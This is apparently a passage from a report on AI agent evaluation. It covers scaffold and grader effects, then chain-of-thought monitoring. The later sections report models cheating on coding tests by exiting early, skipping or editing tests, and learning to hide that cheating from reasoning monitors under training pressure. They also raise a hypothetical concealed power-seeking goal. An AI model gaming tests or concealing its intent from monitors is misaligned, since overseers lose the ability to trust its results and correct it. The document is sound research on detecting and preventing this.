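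For general claims about agents, Hardy and colleagues recommend spreading the tasks over several benchmarks. They project that this would raise the reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75 with the same number of tasks.

### The grader as a source of variation

Hardy and colleagues' analysis has no separate component for the grader. It leaves inconsistent grading in the residual because nobody had graded the same run more than once. That is reasonable for random mistakes, which average out over many tasks. But if a grader consistently favoured one scaffold's output, that bias would look like a real effect of the scaffold.

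Researchers can include the grader as a source of variation if they collect the right data. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using AI to rate language learners, treats the AI rater's prompt and underlying model as two such sources. Including the grader in an evaluation of agents would add σ²(model–grader)/g to the noise, where g is the number of graders. If σ²(model–grader) were 0.3 in the invented example, using a single grader would lower reliability from 0.83 to 0.66 with 50 tasks and three scaffolds.

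Running an AI judge twice with the same instruction doesn't measure how much its scores depend on the instruction's wording. In a pilot described in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge gave the same scores both times, for a perfect reliability of 1.000, but a consistently bad judge would have got the same result. The paper therefore varied the wording of the scoring instruction. In its simulations, a judge that never changed its verdict under a fixed wording had an average reliability of 0.865 once the choice of wording counted as a source of error.

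### Conversations that nobody graded

A scaffold can determine whether the grader runs at all, as Liu found on HAL's version of τ-bench's airline tasks. The leaderboard compared Tool-Calling, a scaffold built for τ-bench, with HAL's all-purpose Generalist. For the nine models that ran in both, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling on the 41 tasks that involve the database. A reader might have concluded from this gap that general-purpose agents are worse at customer service.

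τ-bench's program grades a conversation only when it formally ends. This happens if the agent calls a tool that ends it, such as a transfer to a human, or if the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. The Generalist finishes its own loop, sends one closing message and quits. The customer usually doesn't reply with the marker, so the program never checks the database, and HAL stored the run as a failure. The program had graded 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of the Generalist's.

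Liu replayed the ungraded runs, without rerunning any agent, and applied τ-bench's own rule to them. This raised the Generalist's success rate from 30% to 43% and closed the 13-point gap between the two scaffolds. Grading every run also reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise orderings among the 27 runs of models in the two scaffolds.

The tie needs careful interpretation because most of the Generalist's gain came from tasks that only require looking something up, where τ-bench passes any run that leaves the database unchanged. Some of these new passes may be undeserved, although Tool-Calling benefited from the same lenient rule. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist rose only from 28% to 33%, but each of the 23 newly passing runs had made the required change. The Generalist still trailed Tool-Calling for seven of the nine models, and the pooled result is a tie partly because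 the Generalist was well ahead with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Hardy and colleagues' figures for τ-bench have the same problem if they rest on the scores that HAL recorded. Their three scaffolds for the airline tasks include the Generalist and the one whose results HAL withdrew because its examples contained test tasks. Some of what looks like a poor match between a model and a scaffold could then be due to a missing grade or leaked test tasks. Their overall conclusions are safer, because their pooled estimates were generally stable when they left out one benchmark at a time.

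### Old runs under a new grader

When developers correct a benchmark, they can regrade saved runs to keep the old and new scores comparable. Liu checked how well this worked on τ²-bench and found three kinds of problems.

The first came from an announced correction to the banking tasks. Although no pass became a failure in the runs Liu regraded, Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth on the official leaderboard. Nothing went wrong here, but anyone who had copied the old ranking now had an outdated one.

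On the airline tasks, a new release changed the success criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks without warning that scores were no longer comparable. Liu regraded 800 older runs, and 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Regrading moved the models' scores by −7 to +2.5 points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The worst case was on the telecom tasks, where the regrading program failed to recognise the type of agent in four files and so rebuilt their environment without some of the tools the agents had used. The replayed actions then failed, and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The program warned about individual calls but still printed an ordinary-looking score.

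These cases mean a shared scaffold doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Two models run in the same scaffold months apart could get different scores because the grader changed in between. τ²-bench now keeps results from versions 1 and 2 on separate tabs, with a warning not to compare them.

### What a report should disclose

Some leaderboards already publish much of what readers need. ARC Prize now reports two kinds of result for ARC-AGI-3 separately and labels each. Its Standard scaffold is minimal, is the same for every provider, and lets a model choose what notes to keep. Its Provider Adapter uses the provider's features for managing long conversations. ARC Prize also publishes each model's configuration and replays of its runs, declares any tools, and explains why it has left out a reasoning level. But it doesn't average scores over repeated runs, so readers can't tell how much a score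 varies between runs.

Epoch AI gives similar detail for SWE-bench Verified. It uses 484 of the 500 tasks and shows that leaving out the other 16 barely matters, since GPT-5 mini's score on SWE-bench's shared-scaffold leaderboard would fall only from 59.9% to 59.8%. It also states its token limits and that a model exceeding them must submit its work as it stands.

SWE-bench's shared-scaffold leaderboard and ARC Prize's two labels are both good rules, but ARC Prize's is better when the budget allows. Using one scaffold for every model gives a clean comparison but doesn't show how much the results depend on that scaffold. With ARC Prize's two scores, readers can see the 37-point gap between them.

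Taken together, the failures in this section suggest a minimum that any report of an agent's score should state:

- whether the score describes the model or the model together with its scaffold;
- the scaffold and its version, along with the prompt, tools, reasoning effort, number of attempts and limits on tokens or time;
- how many scaffolds the evaluator tried for each model, and whether the reported tasks helped to choose among them;
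- the version of the grader and of the task data, and what the grader saw;
- how many runs started, how many the grader scored, and how the evaluator counted the rest;
- for a claim about models, the results in at least one other scaffold, with a measure of uncertainty.

Evaluators who report costs should also explain how they calculated them. Liu found that HAL had counted some model calls twice. The reported usage was exactly double the correct figure in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46 others.

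Most of this fits in a few lines, as in this invented example: "Model A solved 61% of 484 tasks (95% interval 57% to 65%) in scaffold X 2.1, with a command line as its only tool, high reasoning effort, one attempt and a limit of 2 million tokens. We gave grader 1.3 only the patch. It scored 481 runs, and we counted the three that crashed as failures. In scaffold Y, with the same tasks and grader, Model A solved 55%. We tried no other scaffolds."

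## Whether grading a model's reasoning makes it less informative

Reporting what the grader saw helps readers interpret a score, but it can't undo any effect the grading had on the model. Developers train models on graders' scores. If a grader deducts marks whenever a model writes that it plans to skip the tests, the model may stop skipping tests, or it may keep skipping them and stop writing about it. In the second case, evaluators would lose some of their best evidence of cheating. Although reasoning often misleads judges about whether an answer is right, it can reveal a great deal about what the model was trying to do.

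### What monitors learn from reasoning and from actions

A monitor is a language model that looks for signs of a particular behaviour in another model's record. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated or relied on a hint. OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three kinds:

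- In intervention evaluations, researchers change something in the model's situation and test whether the monitor can tell that the change affected what the model did.
- Process evaluations use tasks with few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In outcome-property evaluations, researchers can already check something about the output, such as whether the code cheats, and the monitor has to predict it.

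The main measure, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains, is

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity,

where sensitivity is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheats and clears 90% of honest runs scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags at random scores 0.25 at best.

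Intervention evaluations need an extra safeguard because a change that had no effect leaves the monitor nothing to detect. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses OpenAI's public evaluations, describes sampling 30 responses with the change and 30 without it. It uses some responses to select the problems where the change mattered and others to calculate the score. Using the same responses for both would favour problems where the effect looked large by chance.

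OpenAI found that monitoring a model's reasoning worked substantially better than monitoring only its actions and final outputs in almost every setting. With o4-mini, it compared monitors that saw the reasoning, the actions and answer, or everything. Letting the monitor think for longer helped more when it could see the model's reasoning. Models that reasoned for longer were also easier to monitor, so a developer could replace a large model with a smaller one that reasons more, though this would take more computing and the smaller model would be slightly less capable. But models were very hard to monitor on one test of sycophancy, which is changing an answer to please the user.

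Evaluators can also get more information from a finished run by asking the model a follow-up question, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" In OpenAI's preliminary tests, this improved monitoring, but it helped less when the monitor saw the model's reply without its new reasoning.

An earlier OpenAI study gives a better idea of how much reasoning can add. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported on a frontier model that, during training, had discovered two ways to cheat on coding tasks. It could end the program before all the tests had run, or raise an exception that skipped them. They used GPT-4o as the monitor.

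| What the monitor saw | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Caught overall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Precision is the share of flagged runs that contained one of these two cheats. It understates how well both monitors performed, since they also flagged other kinds of cheating.

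### Penalizing bad thoughts

Baker and colleagues then tested what happens when a monitor like this affects the reward. They trained a less advanced model on coding tasks where it could edit the tests, though its instructions forbade this. A program counted a run as cheating if it passed only because of such edits. One version of the training rewarded the model for passing the tests, while the other also required it to avoid triggering a monitor that read only its reasoning.

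The penalized model cheated less than the unpenalized one and wrote more honest solutions. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of these cases, whereas the unpenalized model's cheating was nearly always explicit in its reasoning. In one run, the penalized model's reasoning covered several plausible causes of a bug, but the model then changed the test so that it would always pass.

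Some invented numbers show why this can happen. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 30% of the time, cheating always passes the tests, and a run that the grader flags earns nothing. The model can cheat openly, by writing about its plan, or silently. Roughly following the rates in the table above, a grader that reads the reasoning catches 95% of open cheats and 60% of silent ones, while a grader that sees only actions catches 60% of both. The average rewards are then:

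| | Honest attempt | Open cheating | Silent cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader reads the reasoning | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Grader sees only actions | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Both graders reward cheating on this task, but only the one that reads the reasoning gives the model an incentive to hide the cheating. Early in training, the model may not have learned to cheat silently. If so, its options are an honest attempt at 0.30 and open cheating at 0.05, and the penalty works as intended. This fits Baker and colleagues' finding that the penalty was a pure improvement at first. Silent cheating was rewarded even more in their experiment, because the monitor had no access to the edits to the tests.

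Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, makes the general argument that training can favour breaking a safety rule whenever this earns more reward, after penalties, than obeying it. More training can then make the model better at evading the monitor. But the model has to be able to cheat without writing out its plan, and Baker and colleagues note that complicated cheats may be much harder to carry out this way.

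These results also complicate the case for rewarding good reasoning steps (process grading), which researchers had often considered safer than rewarding good outcomes. Baker and colleagues point out that their penalty was a form of process grading, and it made the reasoning less informative. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) therefore advises developers not to apply strong supervision to reasoning, and to be extremely cautious even with light supervision. If the raw reasoning is unfit for users to read, a separate model can summarize it.

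### Training, choosing a version and testing once

How much pressure a grade puts on the reasoning depends on what the developer does with it.

Training rewards put the most pressure on a model's reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the model after each batch of scored runs, so even a slight preference in the grader can affect the model many times. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, but a million scored runs could carry up to a million bits about what the grader scores highly.

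**Choosing between versions** applies much less pressure than training does. Picking the best of eight finished models provides at most three bits of information (2³ = 8), but it can still favour concealment. Suppose all eight cheat in 20% of runs, but the share of cheats missing from their reasoning varies by model from 5% to 30%. A developer who counts only the cheats mentioned in the reasoning will see rates from 19% down to 14%, and will choose the version that omits the most because it looks the most honest. The effect could accumulate if the developer builds each new generation from the version chosen this way. Redwood Research, in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, likewise warns that selecting against observed cheating may favour cheating that is harder to notice.

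A one-off evaluation doesn't change the model being tested, so it applies no pressure to that model, even if the grader reads all of the reasoning and changes the score because of it. But an evaluation stops being one-off if the developer reruns it after each change to the model until the score improves, or trains a later model on the runs that got good grades.

Fixing loopholes falls somewhere between training and choosing a version. Baker and colleagues used their monitor to find bugs in the training tasks, then fixed them. They acknowledge that this misses the bugs the model exploits without saying so, and that further training could gradually reinforce that behavior. They had not found evidence of this.

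### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have accidentally given graders access to models' reasoning during training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Graders also had access to Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to prevent this.

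Redwood argues that someone who inspected 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have noticed the larger error. If 8% of examples contain reasoning, the chance that 100 random examples include none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of catching the smaller error.

Redwood also suggests an automatic check in which the developer changes only the reasoning in a sample of runs and sees whether the reward changes. This works like giving a grader the same finished output with two different logs to see whether it rewards visible effort.

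Redwood's article praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake. OpenAI then built a system to detect it, scanned its past training runs, and found that some graders had seen the reasoning of its own recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account, which concludes that the error probably did little harm. OpenAI had three kinds of evidence:

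- The affected graders gave much the same rewards with and without access to the reasoning.
- The models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, and again saw no effect on the score. It didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- OpenAI deliberately graded reasoning in several experiments, nearly all of which affected more samples than the accident had affected in any released model. The properties of the reasoning that it measured didn't change.

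Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI. Its reviewer estimates that the evidence removes 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for these methods to detect.

For example, suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the runs that the affected grader scored, and the grader marked it down each time. That grader scored 1.5% of all runs, so it would have penalized the model for this in 15 runs per million. Over a very large training run, those penalties might still teach the model not to mention the goal.

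OpenAI's comparison of graders couldn't rule this out. It compared a grader that was given the reasoning with graders that weren't, and used the disagreement between two differently worded graders without the reasoning as a baseline. The reviewer suggests that those two could easily disagree 3% of the time, in which case an extra 1% of disagreement would go unnoticed, and an extra 0.1% certainly would. The monitorability score probably wouldn't reveal the change either, because the model's reasoning would reveal just as much about everything else.

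The reviewer puts the chance that something like this happened at about 3%. OpenAI staff said they considered the scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. They also couldn't disclose how much reinforcement learning they had used, which an outsider would need to know to judge whether 15 runs per million is a lot.

Even in this scenario, the reasoning would probably still reveal most harmful actions, but developers would no longer learn of the model's goal before it acted on it. Redwood would like OpenAI to run further experiments that penalize rare statements of this kind. Until someone runs them, the evidence supports the claim that the accident had no large effect, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

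### A measurable effect at Google

Google has measured a clear effect from training that puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. It estimated the effect by analysing an existing training run that was not part of any production model. The analysis is described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This makes it much more likely that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention its hacks less often.

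The 61% figure is the fall in suspicious words, not in the number of hacks the model mentioned. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen by only 10%, from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. So the model probably also used fewer suspicious words when it did mention a hack, or in honest runs. An evaluator who only searched the reasoning for those words would have concluded that hacking had more than halved.

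This was a small run, and Google inferred the hacks from features of the solutions, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But the result is consistent with OpenAI's. OpenAI's graders gave nearly the same rewards whether or not they saw the reasoning, so they put little pressure on it, while Google's run put pressure on it directly. How much reasoning the grader sees may therefore matter less than how strongly that reasoning affects the reward.

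### When the grader sees only the output

Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't fully protect it, because the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, and a habit learned in one can spread to the other.

In the toy environments of *Research note optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalized a model for admitting in its final output that it had cheated in a particular way to complete the task. The model also stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning, which no grader had penalized, even when that information was relevant to completing the task.

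Other parts of the training can have a similar effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom, from UK AISI, compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks. One run included a KL penalty, a common technique that discourages a model from drifting too far from its original word choices. The model trained with the penalty cheated with reasoning that didn't match what it did, while the other model's reasoning did match. This may be because the original model would rarely have written "I'll exploit this bug", so the penalty discouraged that sentence. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference could have another cause.

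Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that this kind of spillover matters more than the accidents. He guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because they don't clearly distinguish their reasoning from their output and sometimes think in the output, where graders can see it. Redwood's review of OpenAI adds that developers sometimes train new models on text from older ones, which could pass on uninformative reasoning long after they have fixed the original error.

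Baum argues that rewards can favour motivated reasoning even when they don't depend directly on the reasoning. For example, a model that convinces itself that a rule doesn't apply may be more likely to break it and collect the reward. Its reasoning would then contain a sincere-sounding justification instead of an admission, and a monitor looking for bad intentions could miss it.

Spillover doesn't always occur. OpenAI tracked monitorability through two large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose at first and then changed little. Whether spillover occurs may depend on what the graders punish. Rewarding a model for correct maths answers gives it little incentive to conceal how it found them, but penalising it for admitting to something does give it an incentive to conceal.

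Reasoning can also become less informative when no grader scores it. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra seems to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Astra was also harder to monitor than earlier models in OpenAI's standard evaluations. An OpenAI researcher quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* attributes this to the model's greater intelligence rather than to direct pressure on its reasoning.

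Developers may soon be able to estimate how much of what a model leaves out of its reasoning is due to graders that read the reasoning and how much is due to graders that read only the output. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for working out which training pressures make a trait more common, and it could provide these estimates if it works on large training runs.

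### Reading reasoning without scoring it

An evaluator may read and even score a finished model's reasoning, as long as the result doesn't influence training. METR can mark a run as a failure because the reasoning shows that the model cheated, and this doesn't teach the model to hide its cheating. A rule against reading the reasoning would lose that evidence for no benefit. The important rule is that graders whose scores become rewards should not see the reasoning.

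This rule is hard to keep, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have broken it by accident. Developers can check that they are following it by changing the reasoning in a sample of training runs and confirming that the rewards stay the same. Evaluators who share their records with a developer can ask the developer to agree not to train on the records or the auditor's verdicts.

An auditor who finds cheating during training should have the loophole fixed rather than have the run penalized for what the model wrote. The auditor should also look for loopholes in other ways, such as examining actions and testing whether wrong solutions can pass, so that repairs aren't limited to the loopholes that models mention using.

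A developer choosing between versions should first measure cheating by behaviour. On ImpossibleBench, for example, every pass is a cheat, so the developer can count cheats without reading the reasoning. The auditor can then read those runs and record how many cheats the model mentioned. If two versions cheat equally often, but one mentions it in 90% of cases and the other in 60%, the developer should prefer the first. Google could calculate the rate of silent hacking only because it could recognize hacks without relying on what the model wrote.
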